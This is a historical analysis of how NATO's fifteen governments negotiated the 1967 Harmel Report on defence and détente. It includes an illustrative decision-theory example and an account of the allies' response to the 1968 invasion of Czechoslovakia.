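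He took a darker view of Soviet aims than most ministers did. He thought that Moscow wanted a weak and divided Europe under its own control, and that any agreement with Washington would be a step towards this. He did not object to détente itself, but wanted the West to use it to free Eastern Europe gradually from Soviet control, with NATO coordinating the effort so that Moscow could not play one ally against another. His diary is good evidence of what he feared, but it contains little to show that the Americans were planning the bargain he suspected.

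### The Special Group and the Soviet questionnaire

The French had agreed to the study in December 1966 on condition that it did not lead to political integration. When the Belgians began discussing procedure in January, the French said it was not the right time for political initiatives in NATO, but they went along when the Council set up a Special Group on 22 February 1967. Any government could send a representative, and all fifteen did. Brosio, rather than Harmel, chaired the group.

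On 3 March Brosio met Cleveland and de Staercke, and they agreed that there was no point in dividing up the work until the allies had decided what the study was for. That decision raised large questions about Soviet foreign policy, the meaning of détente and the duty to consult. Brosio found nobody willing to discuss these questions seriously at the group's meetings on 6 and 14 March. The governments still set up four sub-groups in April, on East-West relations, relations among the allies, defence policy, and developments outside the treaty area.

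NATO's online catalogue of the exercise's papers, *Future Tasks of the Alliance*, partly shows how the question about the Soviet Union became a questionnaire. On 18 April Adam Watson, the British official who led the East-West sub-group with a West German colleague, asked Brosio for a contribution, and Brosio's staff drafted questions the same day. Brosio and the British discussed them for a fortnight, and on 5 May his office issued a paper on Soviet foreign policy and Europe for the sub-group to discuss. The catalogue dates the rapporteurs' version to 6 May and lists two sets of national comments on its questions, from the Netherlands on 19 June and Denmark on 24 June. The Belgians sent a general note on East-West relations in the same week. The Turkish ambassador, Nuri Birgi, commented on 7 July, but on a different paper, about the alliance's political aims.

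The Dutch and the Danes were near opposite ends of Cleveland's range, so it was hard to build a joint answer from their replies. Brosio had wanted the allies to settle the question of Soviet intentions first, but they wrote the Harmel Report without doing so.

### Four rapporteurs and their reports

Each sub-group had a rapporteur, who ran the discussion and wrote the report. The allies agreed that the rapporteurs would be personally responsible for their reports, which would not bind anyone. This let the rapporteurs write frankly, but it also let them ignore their own sub-groups, as two of them largely did.

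The Scandinavians objected to a West German rapporteur for East-West relations, so the allies paired Klaus Schütz of West Germany with Watson. Everyone agreed that NATO still had to deter an attack. But many governments thought deterrence alone no longer persuaded the public, especially young people, that the alliance was needed, and they wanted the management of détente as a second reason for it. Bozo, in *Détente versus Alliance* (1998), similarly describes the political side of NATO's troubles in these years as a crisis of legitimacy. The sub-group split over who would manage détente. The West Germans, with strong French support, wanted to keep control of their Eastern policy and protect the four powers' special rights in Berlin. Watson and Schütz wrote that the allies would need both bilateral and multilateral contacts with the East, and they proposed no new NATO machinery.

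The worst quarrel was in the group on relations among the allies (number two in NATO's archive, though Kaplan swaps its number with the defence group's). The Belgians had named Paul-Henri Spaak, a former foreign minister who had been NATO's secretary-general soon after the Three Wise Men gave their advice, to draft its report. Spaak turned their call for stronger consultation into a demand that members adopt a "common policy" on current issues. He also criticised French policy directly and warned that Communism had renounced none of its aims. The French objected vehemently, and the Danes and Canadians supported them, but Spaak would not change his text.

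Spaak could see that his demand had no chance. France wanted a Europe of strong, independent states, while he wanted an Atlantic community. He concluded that the allies could make no real progress while this "fundamental divergency of views" lasted (quoted in Rynning). He was right that the fifteen governments would not accept a common policy, but three months later they made some progress without resolving the disagreement.

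Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, had an easier task on defence, because after the French withdrawal the other fourteen governments had already agreed on most military matters. He recommended that NATO explore balanced force reductions and create a permanent committee on arms control and disarmament. Only France opposed the committee.

Canada and Italy declined to provide a rapporteur for the fourth group, on problems outside the treaty area. The Dutch appointed C. L. Patijn, a professor of international relations. American interest in these problems made Europeans wonder whether Europe was still Washington's first priority. Patijn wrote that NATO's task beyond the treaty area was to devise common policies for its members, and at least five governments joined France in objecting that he had gone too far.

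In September Couve de Murville warned Brosio that France would firmly oppose the allies if they meant to embarrass it, and he would not promise to attend the December meeting. He told Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Paris, that France was ready for a "showdown", and complained that the allies were turning an academic study into a set of principles and recommendations. When Brosio told Cleveland about his conversation with Couve, Cleveland replied that nobody in the United States regarded the French as allies any longer and that it would not matter if they left. By 9 October the quarrel was in the press, and Stars and Stripes (1967), the American forces' newspaper, reported that the French objected especially to Spaak's group and that a second NATO crisis was possible.

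### What Washington wanted and what it got

The Americans had expected trouble over drafting. On 6 September, in the *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1967), Secretary of State Dean Rusk told his diplomats to keep the sub-groups from negotiating language that represented the "lowest common denominator of fifteen national positions". He wanted well-argued reports from the rapporteurs, a short paper for ministers, and a short public document. The sub-group reports had to contain all the basic ideas, and each needed at least one major, clearly defined proposal. Otherwise, Rusk thought, the public would see only familiar statements about Western strength.

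The ministers' final text included only some of what he asked for:

| American aim, September 1967 | What the fifteen approved in December |
|---|---|
| A special group on European security, responsible to the Council | A promise to review suitable policies, with the permanent Council in charge |
| A proposal, preferably from Belgium, for a "European caucus" within NATO | No such proposal |
| A new high-level committee on arms control and more staff for it | A promise to intensify existing studies |
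| A right for smaller groups of allies to consult under NATO auspices on problems elsewhere | Consultation among "such of them as wish to do so", without commitment |
| More frequent meetings of senior officials from the capitals | Experts from the capitals as one possible way of doing the follow-up |
| A brief public document with the greatest possible impact | The seventeen-paragraph report |

The Americans got their public document, two modest improvements in consultation, and a statement that NATO had work to do in the years ahead. They got no new institution. Rusk had also wanted a clear case for the integrated military system, which France had just left, but the Harmel Report does not mention it.

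Harmel's tactics may have made agreement harder. He had asked the sub-groups for bold reports, and Spaak and Patijn wrote them. The CIA judged that making the rapporteurs personally responsible for their reports had produced "some very subjective reports on which agreement proved difficult". The reports also contained passages that the French could attack. Still, the final text went further than the least that every ally would accept. The French had wanted only a passage in the communiqué, but the other fourteen allies got a separate report.

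### From Ditchley to Brussels

The rapporteurs met for the last time on 11 and 12 October at Ditchley Park, an English country house. Robert Bowie of the State Department and the Belgian official von Bellinghen summarized the four reports in sixteen pages, apparently leaving out the phrases most likely to offend. Patijn disliked the result and rewrote two sections. When the rapporteurs sent the summary on, they wrote in an accompanying letter that it was no substitute for their reports.

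Seydoux rejected this summary on 25 October, complaining that the principle of a common NATO policy appeared on almost every page. With the other ambassadors "verging on despair", Brosio offered to write a new list of questions that did not refer to any earlier document. Cleveland was pleased, because the French would spend their energy on Brosio's paper and leave the Ditchley summary intact.

The West Germans then negotiated directly with the French, and the two sides agreed on a short statement about future political work. But on the morning of 7 November, when the Special Group was to meet, Seydoux cancelled the agreement. De Gaulle and Couve had discussed the matter the day before. France would now accept only some language in the December communiqué, with no new committees or declarations. At the meeting, most of the other governments spoke in favour of a work programme. Seydoux asked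 for a night to consult Paris, then said he would "stand aside" while Brosio drafted a report to ministers, which he called a "superfluous seventh document".

Few people expected much at this point. The Dutch foreign minister, Joseph Luns, thought nothing significant could come of the exercise. Denmark and Italy suggested giving ministers an interim report and postponing the final one until June 1968. The West Germans hoped Brosio would sign the report himself, so that they would not have to endorse something France opposed.

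The Belgians helped to break the deadlock by agreeing informally with the French, between 18 and 20 November, on points for a ministerial declaration. Under these points, the alliance should strengthen the cohesion of its fifteen members, "though not controlling national policy" and without acting as an executive agency for agreements among them. This gave the drafters a formula that France could accept. On 22 November Seydoux first argued that Brosio's draft could not serve as a basis for discussion, then let the others go through it without committing himself. They took twelve hours to produce a report.

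Bagnato dates this draft to November, and the CIA's description of the meeting of 22 November shows that she is right, although NATO's web history says that the international staff wrote the summary report in early December. The ministers only had to choose among the alternative phrases that the Special Group had left open.

The disputed phrases concerned Soviet military strength, bilateral and multilateral contacts with the East, and the harmonising of national policies. The disputes set France against the other fourteen governments, except Italy, which still wanted a postponement because it feared that a quarrel with France would affect its coming elections. Nearly all the governments, whether hopeful or sceptical about Moscow's intentions, could accept the same wording.

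In November, the fourteen proposed to say that the way to peace was "not to dissolve existing groupings" but to use them constructively for détente. The CIA's analysts took this as an attack on de Gaulle's foreign policy. When the bargaining ended in December, ministers had removed the part about dissolving groupings but kept the part about using the alliance.

### What France and West Germany conceded

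France gave up the principle it had defended all year by signing a public document that made the search for better East-West relations one of NATO's two main functions and gave the permanent Council open-ended political work. In return, France secured a text that did not oblige members to follow a common policy and created no new institutions. The CIA memorandum explains the report's praise for NATO's existing methods as a concession to the French dislike of new institutions.

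Rynning argues that France had run out of good alternatives, since de Gaulle had done so much to promote détente that he could hardly oppose it. The CIA memorandum adds a more practical reason. The other fourteen allies had hinted that if France stayed obstinate, they might move much of the work to the Defence Planning Committee, where it had no seat. A French veto would then have stopped a declaration by all fifteen, but the political work would have continued without France having a say in it.

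The fourteen were also losing their reluctance to isolate France. Cleveland reported after the November meeting that "some of the usual wells of sympathy for French obstinacy had run dry". The Danes, Canadians and West Germans now insisted on a public document that went beyond the usual communiqué. But they still wanted France in the alliance. The Scandinavians valued France as a counterweight to West Germany, and the West Germans wanted to keep an alliance that included France and gave them a place to discuss reunification. Cleveland had remarked on letting the French leave, but most allies would not have supported doing so, which limited how hard anyone could push France.

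West Germany conceded that détente could begin before the allies had solved the German question, and it accepted the prospect of a general East-West conference. It kept the right to conduct its own contacts with the East, and the text recognised the special responsibilities of the four powers and treated reunification as part of any final settlement. West Germany had also asked that the text not specify how NATO would supervise détente, and the final version did not.

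Bonn had no better alternatives than Paris did. If it had insisted on reunification before détente, the other allies could have pursued détente without it, and Moscow could easily have blamed the West Germans for every delay. It could have moved closer to de Gaulle, but most West German politicians feared that this would pull the country away from NATO. Rynning therefore sees détente inside a solid alliance as Bonn's only remaining choice. That seems right for 1967, though Brandt would not have considered it much of a sacrifice.

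Brosio wrote in his diary that the text was "insipid" and reduced, but admitted that it prevented a showdown with France and let the alliance survive with a programme that was "more or less illusory, but more or less decorous". He considered the outcome less disastrous than he had foreseen.

### Whose report was it?

The Harmel Report is named after a Belgian, and people often treat it as an achievement of the smaller allies. Belgium made it possible. Harmel took care to win over every government, including the French, before he put his proposal to the Council. France would probably have vetoed the same study in 1966 if the United States had proposed it. A year later, Belgian diplomats found the wording on national policy that France could accept. Denmark and Canada helped defeat Spaak's proposed common policy and then joined in insisting on a public text.

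The smaller allies supplied less of the content. Three of the five rapporteurs came from Britain, West Germany and the United States, and an American co-wrote the Ditchley summary. NATO's web history credits Kohler with describing the policy as a two-pillar security strategy. Countries also sometimes tabled ideas that were not their own. In September, Rusk instructed American diplomats to get Belgium or another ally to propose the European caucus, because the State Department did not want to take the initiative itself.

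The British were also early and active contributors, and there is a case that they wrote the doctrine, but the evidence falls short of that. On 12 July 1967 the British delegation submitted a paper called "Measures towards a peaceful order in Europe", and the Harmel Report later made a "peaceful order in Europe" NATO's ultimate political purpose. According to NATO's *Future Tasks of the Alliance*, Watson drafted suggestions on 17 July for the basic ideas underlying all the rapporteurs' papers. But the West Germans had already submitted a paper on the alliance's political aims in April, Kohler sent the rapporteurs his own memorandum on 18 July, and the Belgians circulated an outline of the general report at the end of the month. The British had also wanted NATO itself to develop moves towards a settlement, but the final text left most contacts with the East to individual governments.

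The evidence indicates that Belgium prompted the study and did much of the diplomacy, British and American officials did much of the drafting, and France and West Germany set the limits of what the text could say.

The public could not have known this at the time, because the sub-group reports stayed secret. In the published text, NATO's ministers called the five rapporteurs "eminent personalities" and thanked them for their analyses, but did not adopt the analyses. NATO's archive shows that in the summer of 1992 officials were still dealing with a request to release the reports.

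## How could governments with different beliefs follow one policy?

The allies disagreed about Soviet intentions roughly as much at the end of 1967 as they had at the start, but they now had a common policy. The Harmel Report's dual mandate was a standing commitment to pursue defence and détente together. Governments that feared Moscow and those that thought it was nearly ready to settle could both accept this policy, because it made sense under either belief.

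Judges do something similar. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that people who disagree about general theory can still agree on the outcome of a particular case. But a court can close a case, while NATO's members had to keep acting together for years, even if events pushed their views of Moscow further apart. They needed a text they could all accept despite both their present disagreement and later ones.

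### How the ministers wrote around the disagreement

In paragraph 5 the ministers gave NATO tasks without first asking anyone to accept a finding about Moscow, so a government's signature revealed little about what it believed. Even West Germany, one of the more sceptical allies, had its own reasons for wanting the exercise, and they didn't require a high opinion of the Soviet leadership. According to Macintyre, in *Britain, Germany and the Harmel report*, Bonn saw a chance to reinforce its Ostpolitik, the policy of improving relations with the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and East Germany. It also wanted its allies to treat the German problem as an essential part of any European settlement.

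The allies argued about their beliefs in private. The Special Group met five times in March 1967 to encourage wide-ranging discussion, and NATO issued no official minutes of its meetings or those of the sub-groups. Ambassadors could therefore speak frankly about Moscow with less risk of having to defend their remarks at home.

The ministers also wrote in paragraph 5 that collective defence was "the necessary condition" for relaxing tensions. This addressed the sceptics' main objection to détente, that Moscow might cheat. If NATO kept its forces, a failed overture would do it much less harm.

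Robert Jervis (1978) makes the general argument in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, starting from Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who will starve if he misses a meal may chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. Jervis concludes that fear of being exploited drives mistrust between states more than anything else. When exploitation would do a state little harm, it can wait to see what its opponent does before choosing, and it "need not act at the first, and ambiguous, sign of menace".

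Jervis illustrates this with Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain could be relaxed about upheavals on the Continent because, as an island, it would still have time to stop an aggressor after his intentions became clear. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and could not wait that long. West Germany in 1967 was in something like Austria's position, but allied forces on its soil made its position more like Britain's, so misjudging Moscow was less dangerous.

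This argument supports defence only up to a point. Jervis adds that a state that makes itself safe by becoming stronger than everyone else gives its neighbours more to fear. He thinks cooperation has the best chance when a state would lose little from being cheated but a great deal if cooperation broke down altogether, and that mutual deterrence comes close to this situation. The ministers promised to maintain a "balance of forces", which fits his advice better than a promise of superiority would have.

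Under paragraph 7, the allies could set their own policies but were asked to consult one another. Denmark could improve its relations with Poland without waiting for West Germany to share its optimism, and West Germany did not have to act on that optimism. This freedom alone would have alarmed the sceptics, who worried about another ally striking a private bargain with Moscow. Consultation let them hear of an overture in time to object, and it showed the ally making the overture which parts would upset the others most. The CIA thought the study's greatest effect might have been to make every government consider the others' viewpoints during a year of quarrelling. The allies had learned more about one another than about the Soviet Union, which was useful because they were going to keep disagreeing.

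In paragraphs 12, 13, 16 and 17 the ministers ordered more study instead of reaching a verdict. Watson and Schütz, the rapporteurs on East-West relations, had called for urgent study of the kind of European settlement the allies should work towards, and the State Department had wanted an investigation of European security "on continuing basis". A study committed nobody to a policy, so sceptics could agree to one easily, while optimists got a permanent place on the agenda. Promising further study could also win over a reluctant government. Italy wanted to postpone the whole report, and a week before ministers approved it the CIA predicted that they might placate the Italians by listing issues for detailed examination in the coming months. Paragraph 17, which refers to "significant problems" without naming any, looks a lot like such a concession. The danger was that study would replace action,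 and the same CIA analysts wrote that the real test of the exercise would be how much of it the allies carried out.

Paragraphs 8 and 9 left the pace of détente open and set no timetable for what the ministers called "a long-term process". In September the State Department had wanted a clear statement of the need for a "careful balance between detente and deterrence", but the ministers never said what the right balance was. The allies could therefore slow down after a bad year, or speed up after a good one, without reopening the text. Reopening it would have required the consent of all fifteen again, and the negotiations in November 1967 had been difficult.

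### A worked example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows when an agreement like this holds. The numbers are illustrative, and no government used anything like them in 1967.

Let *p* be the probability, in one ally's opinion, that Moscow wants a settlement. Each ally has its own *p*. The alliance can choose defence alone, détente alone or both, and every ally values the results as follows:

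| Policy | Value if Moscow wants a settlement | Value if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Defence alone | 4 | 6 |
| Détente alone | 9 | 0 |
| Both | 8 | 5 |

Détente alone is the best choice if Moscow is sincere, because the allies get their settlement and save the cost of the army, but it is a disaster if Moscow is not. Defence alone is safe but wastes the chance of a settlement. Doing both scores one point below the best choice whether or not Moscow is sincere.

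An ally that does not know which case is true can weight the two values by their probabilities:

- Defence alone is worth 4*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 − 2*p*.
- Détente alone is worth 9*p*.
- Both together are worth 8*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 + 3*p*.

Defence and détente together are better than defence alone when 5 + 3*p* is greater than 6 − 2*p*, or when *p* is above 0.2. They are better than détente alone when 5 + 3*p* is greater than 9*p*, or when *p* is below 5/6 (about 0.83). Every ally whose estimate of *p* falls between these limits prefers to do both, so one that puts the chance of Soviet sincerity at 25% and one that puts it at 75% will vote for the same policy.

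Scholars of international relations call this hedging. A government that hedges gives up the best possible result to avoid the worst, much as a householder buys fire insurance. Scholars usually apply the term to a single state that is unsure about a stronger one. Hedging has a further advantage in an alliance, because members can agree to it without first agreeing on how likely each outcome is.

So far the example assumes that defence and détente do not interfere with each other. If each does some harm to the other, the value of doing both falls by an amount *c*, to 5 + 3*p* − *c*. The lower limit then rises to (1 + *c*)/5 and the upper limit falls to (5 − *c*)/6. When *c* is 1, only allies with a *p* between 0.4 and 0.67 still prefer both. The limits meet when *c* is 19/11, or about 1.7, and above that no ally prefers both, whatever it believes about Moscow.

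| Ally's *p* | Defence alone | Détente alone | Both, *c* = 0 | Both, *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.7 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 8.1 | 7.7 | 6.7 |

The allies with a *p* of 0.3 and 0.7 both prefer the combined policy when *c* is 0. When *c* is 1, the sceptic switches to defence alone and the optimist to détente alone, so the alliance loses its common policy even though neither ally has changed its mind about Moscow.

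The agreement therefore depends on defence and détente interfering little with each other. Differences of belief matter less, provided that no government is close to certain. Because every NATO member had to consent, the most extreme government mattered more than the average one, and governments at the extremes are the first to leave the agreement as *c* rises.

### How defence and détente can harm each other

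When the ministers called defence and détente "complementary", they were in effect claiming that *c* was zero or negative. There are good reasons to think it was higher.

The best-known reason is the security dilemma. Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe, even if it does not want to threaten them. Jervis gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet to keep its sea lanes open, but any fleet large enough to do that could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. Germany's own fleet then alarmed the British. NATO's forces in West Germany posed a similar problem, since Moscow could not be sure that the allies would use them only for defence. If NATO's preparations made the Soviet leaders more fearful, defence would reduce the chances of détente.

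Détente can also weaken defence. In the US Department of State's *Paper Prepared in the Bureau of European and Canadian Affairs*, written after the European Community had grown to nine members in 1973, American officials expected "pressures for détente" to add to the forces pulling the allies apart. Public opinion makes this problem harder. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, reports the argument that President Truman had to exaggerate the Soviet threat to win support for opposing it, after which leaders would have suffered politically for trying to reduce tensions. By the same argument, leaders who later exaggerated the benefits of détente made public disappointment likely. A government that wants voters to support both policies has to avoid overselling either, but a moderate message is harder to sell.

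*Balancing Acts*, a roundtable on American strategy towards China by Beckley, Gvosdev and colleagues, describes the same kinds of interference in a present-day rivalry. Takuya Matsuda argues that coercion short of war thrives when the other side is openly reluctant to risk escalation, so reassurance can invite more coercion. Terry Cooke gives the example of advanced computer chips. Washington has tried to keep the most powerful ones from the Chinese army while assuring China that the two countries' technology markets will not separate completely. Cooke thinks this has created uncertainty for American companies and made Beijing more determined to make its own chips. He blames the inconsistency of successive administrations more than the attempt to do both, which suggests that *c* depends partly on how competently governments carry out the policy.

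Governments may also disagree about the size of *c*, and their views of it tend to follow their views of the adversary. Writing about Russia after its annexation of Crimea, Rynning observes that people who want to stand firm regard a gradual opening as appeasement, while people who want to engage think continued sanctions will radicalise the other side. Each camp thinks the other's preferred policy does harm. In the example, the sceptic with a *p* of 0.3 gains only 0.5 from doing both, and the optimist with a *p* of 0.7 gains 0.8, so even a modest suspicion of such harm is enough to make them reject the combination. An ally with a *p* of 0.5 gains 1.5 and would still accept the combination if it suspected much more harm.

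### What can keep the harm small?

Jervis lists several steps a state can take to reassure a rival that it does not mean to attack. It can adopt a plainly defensive posture, increase the rewards for cooperation, protect itself against being cheated, and show that it is willing and able to answer both friendship and hostility. The Harmel Report covers protection against cheating well, and its two tasks amount to a promise to answer either friendship or hostility from Moscow. The ministers wrote nothing about making NATO's forces look less threatening.

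Andrew Kydd adds in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a gesture reassures only if an aggressive government would be reluctant to make it. A friendly speech proves nothing, because aggressive and peaceful governments can make one equally easily. Withdrawing several divisions is better evidence, because a government planning an attack would want to keep them. By this standard, the most useful proposal in the Harmel Report was probably the balanced reduction of forces in paragraph 13. If Moscow agreed, the military threat and the political tension would both fall, and if it refused, NATO would keep its forces and learn a little about Soviet intentions.

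Jervis warns that conciliation endangers a state if its rival is aggressive. He recalls that in 1946 the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov privately told an American reporter that Moscow would meet Western concessions with further demands. Jervis doubts that any reasonable Western policy could have made Stalin feel secure. If he is right, an ally in 1946 would have had good reason to set *p* below 0.2, and defence alone would have been the better policy. Jervis thinks Stalin's successors saw better prospects for peace, though they still took opportunities to expand outside Europe.

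### Limits of the example

The example's most important omission is that governments revise their beliefs as events unfold, whereas it treats *p* as fixed. If détente produces good evidence about Moscow, the combined policy is worth more than its score, because the allies can adjust later. How much more depends on how easily they can interpret Soviet behaviour. Jervis is pessimistic about this, because the same hostile act can come from greed or fear. He points out that if behaviour alone could show which, governments would presumably notice when they were in a security dilemma and try to cope with it.

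The example also treats Moscow's wishes as independent of what NATO does, but in a security dilemma NATO's conduct helps determine whether Moscow wants a settlement. Two possible Soviet attitudes may also be too few. In January 1967, while NATO's governments were discussing how to organise their study, the Soviet Politburo adopted a foreign policy memorandum by Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister. Jervis quotes Gromyko as writing that Washington wanted to stop Communism from spreading, "which is, of course, impossible". A leadership that believed this might sincerely want a settlement in Europe while supporting revolutions elsewhere, so an ally that judged Moscow correctly in Europe could still be badly wrong about it in Africa.

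Jervis also describes a "deep" security dilemma. Both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but technology, events beyond their control or the clash between their social systems make it impossible for both to be safe. Détente might then still produce useful agreements, but not the settlement that the ministers called NATO's ultimate purpose.

Allies also differ in what they could gain or lose. Suppose West Germany fears that a successful détente will end its chance of reunification, and so values both policies that include détente two points lower if Moscow wants a settlement. Détente alone is then worth 7, and doing both is worth 6. The upper limit stays at 0.83, but the lower limit rises from 0.2 to 0.33. A West German government with a *p* of 0.25 would therefore refuse to do both, although a Danish government with the same beliefs would accept.

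The example leaves out bargaining as well. The assurance on Germany in paragraph 8 could gain Bonn's support without changing its view of Moscow. If Bonn believed it, the assurance could restore some or all of the missing points. The example also leaves out what happens if the allies fail to agree. France had to compare the report with the prospect of the other fourteen allies doing the political work without French participation, and it might have signed even if the combined policy was not its first choice.

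### Objections to the formula

The Harmel Report did not settle what Moscow wanted, and texts like it are often criticised for hiding such disagreements. But it is hard to see how the allies could have settled the question in 1967, since historians with access to Soviet archives still argue about it. Jervis illustrates the difficulty with the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev's missiles look defensive if he wanted to protect Cuba and the Soviet Union, and offensive if he wanted to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin. If he wanted that pressure in order to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, they look defensive again. An alliance that had waited for an answer would have had no common policy. NATO (2007) credits the report with blunting pressures that might have led to the alliance's dissolution, though a drift into separate policies was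 the more likely danger.

The complaint had more force when the allies had to choose. They could postpone a judgement about Moscow, but they had to decide whether to attend a conference or station a missile, and the text did not settle those decisions. Rynning makes this criticism of the doctrine in present-day dealings with Russia, calling it a framework for developing policy that "falls short of providing structure and direction". The criticism is fair, because the ministers had given the allies a way to keep talking but left them to work out the direction themselves.

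Another objection is that each ally could support only the half of the policy it liked. This is a serious problem because defence costs more than détente. An army needs money every year, while a foreign minister can pursue détente for little more than the cost of travel and may gain votes by it. An ally that leaves the army to others and works on détente can hope for most of the benefits of both. In the example, it would get 9 if Moscow was sincere and close to 5 if not, which is better than the 8 and 5 available to an ally that pays its share. The report's wording did not discourage this, because paragraph 7 has a sentence about each ally's part in détente but the report has no matching sentence about its part in defence.

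Some specialisation is harmless. Luxembourg's army was too small to decide the military balance, and an ally with good contacts in Eastern Europe might reasonably do more of the diplomacy. The fourteen members in the Defence Planning Committee planned their forces together, which made it harder for any of them to cut its army unnoticed. A defence minister could also now remind the cabinet that its own government had called defence the condition of détente. But the joint planning was outside the report, and the minister's reminder depended on persuasion, so the objection is largely right about the report's text.

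Critics can also say that no Soviet action could prove the formula wrong, a flaw that would make a scientific theory worthless. Its supporters could credit NATO's strength with making détente possible when Moscow was friendly, and say that NATO needed that strength when Moscow was hostile.

The Harmel Report sets out a policy, though, and a policy can make sense when the outcome is uncertain, just as it can make sense to insure a house that may never burn down. The policy should be judged by whether another would have done better. In the example, an ally should give up the combined policy if events push its *p* below 0.2 or above 0.83, or if it finds that *c* is too high. Evidence could also count against parts of the doctrine. If relations with Moscow had kept improving while NATO's forces grew much weaker, it would have been hard to keep calling defence a necessary condition.

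The critics are right that the ministers named no Soviet action that would make them reconsider the policy. Naming one might have made the policy more disciplined, but the allies would have had to agree on what the action meant, and a single act rarely shows whether Moscow is acting from fear or ambition. They might also have been bound to end détente over an incident that most of them wanted to overlook. Without such a test, each government had to decide for itself when the policy no longer made sense.

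## What did the doctrine achieve between 1968 and 1975?

NATO first acted on the Harmel Report in June 1968, when its ministers offered Moscow talks on cutting both sides' armies in Central Europe. Eight weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia. Less than a year after adopting the doctrine, the allies had to decide whether they still wanted détente.

### The Reykjavik offer

The ministers made the offer in Reykjavik on 24 and 25 June. NATO's political advisers had spent the spring working on paragraph 13 of the report, looking for a way to compare the two armies and for models of a fair reduction. In NATO's *Mutual And Balanced Force Reductions* (1968), the ministers required that any cuts be reciprocal, balanced in size and timing, and large enough to matter, and that they keep the existing degree of security at a lower cost. The project took its name, soon shortened to MBFR,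 from the declaration's title.

The offer was also meant for the allies' own parliaments. The ministers affirmed that NATO's overall military capability should not fall except as part of a mutual reduction, so a government that brought troops home on its own would break a public commitment. Mastny (2005), in *Was 1968 a Strategic Watershed of the Cold War?*, describes the declaration as a response to public pressure for cuts in defence spending. The United States itself had announced that it would withdraw 35,000 troops and 96 of its 216 tactical aircraft from Germany.

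France did not join the declaration, which came only from the countries in NATO's defence programme. At the same meeting, NATO's ministers protested against new restrictions on the routes to Berlin, so they evidently saw no need to wait for better Soviet behaviour before proposing talks.

### The invasion of Czechoslovakia

In January 1968 Alexander Dubček replaced Antonín Novotný, a loyal follower of Moscow, as head of the Czechoslovak Communist Party. The party promised freedom of speech and redress for the victims of the 1950s, and in June the parliament abolished advance censorship. Dubček kept insisting that his country would stay in the Warsaw Pact. Mastny reports that most Western experts expected the Soviet leaders to stop short of using force.

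About half a million troops crossed into Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August. Most were Soviet, with token forces from Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria. NATO counted East Germany among the invaders, but Mastny, who used the archives of both alliances, found that its combat units stayed at home to avoid reminding the Czechs of the Nazi occupation.

NATO's headquarters learned of the invasion of Czechoslovakia from the news agencies. Three of its top officials were on holiday, one of them at sea without a radio. The alliance had known for weeks, though, that Soviet forces were in position. On 25 July the chairman of its Military Committee had concluded that they could intervene and that NATO would probably get no warning. But NATO did not know Soviet intentions, which Mastny shows were unsettled until very late. The Soviet leaders set a provisional date at the end of July, went on negotiating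 with Dubček, and gave the final order only on 18 August.

Western governments had kept quiet about Prague because they thought the Soviet decision depended partly on their own conduct. Mastny considers this their crucial error. The Soviet leaders were arguing about the future of Communist rule in Czechoslovakia, and Western restraint had little bearing on that.

A harsher criticism is that détente made the invasion easier. On 19 July the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told his nervous colleagues that there was no danger of a large war and that the international situation was favourable. The Reykjavik offer can only have supported his argument. But NATO's forces protected its members, and Soviet leaders already knew that Czechoslovakia was not one. The West had also not intervened when the Soviet army crushed a revolt in Hungary in 1956, when there was much less détente to protect.

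### Why the allies kept both halves

NATO's staff had a list of the allies' measures against the invading states by 27 August and a fuller one by 9 September (NATO, 1968). On 2 October the Council's ambassadors agreed on a draft report for their ministers, *Political Implications of the Czechoslovakia Crisis* (NATO, 1968). They had to revise their estimate of Soviet policy, but they took it "for granted" that the two goals of defence and détente did not need redefining.

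Their reading of Soviet motives made this easier. The ambassadors concluded that Moscow's overriding motive was "a defensive concern" about the erosion of its own bloc. They thought Soviet conduct had become harder to predict in some ways, since Moscow had badly misjudged how the Czechoslovaks would react and might misjudge others. But it was more predictable in one respect, because they now knew Moscow would use force to keep its authority over the Warsaw Pact. This was terrible for Eastern Europe, but it was not evidence that Moscow planned to attack the West. In the earlier worked example's terms, most allies probably lowered their *p*, but not so far that defence alone became the better policy.

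The ambassadors recommended limiting contacts with the political leaders of the five states they held responsible and responding more warmly to Eastern governments that had stayed out. They said technical work on force reductions should continue quietly, because eagerness would suggest that the allies were unwilling to face what had happened. They also advised against unilateral concessions.

The ministers brought their December meeting forward to 15 and 16 November and largely followed this advice. The members of the defence programme promised better equipment, faster mobilisation of reserves, reinforcements for the flanks and extra money where necessary. According to Mastny, they also cancelled planned or ongoing reductions in conventional forces. In the communiqué, the ministers warned that any Soviet intervention affecting Europe or the Mediterranean "would create an international crisis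 with grave consequences". They admitted that the invasion had seriously set back hopes of a settlement, but wrote that their political goal "in any event" remained secure and peaceful relations with the East.

The Harmel Report's vagueness helped the allies after the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The report set no test of Soviet conduct, so no ally could claim that the invasion had automatically ended détente, and the allies could shift effort towards defence without reopening a text that needed French consent. France would have been hard to persuade. At a meeting of Western European ministers in October, the French minister Jean de Lipkowski firmly condemned the invasion but insisted that the only possible policy was unchanged, according to CVCE's *Extrait du compte rendu de la 354e réunion du Conseil de l'UEO* (1968).

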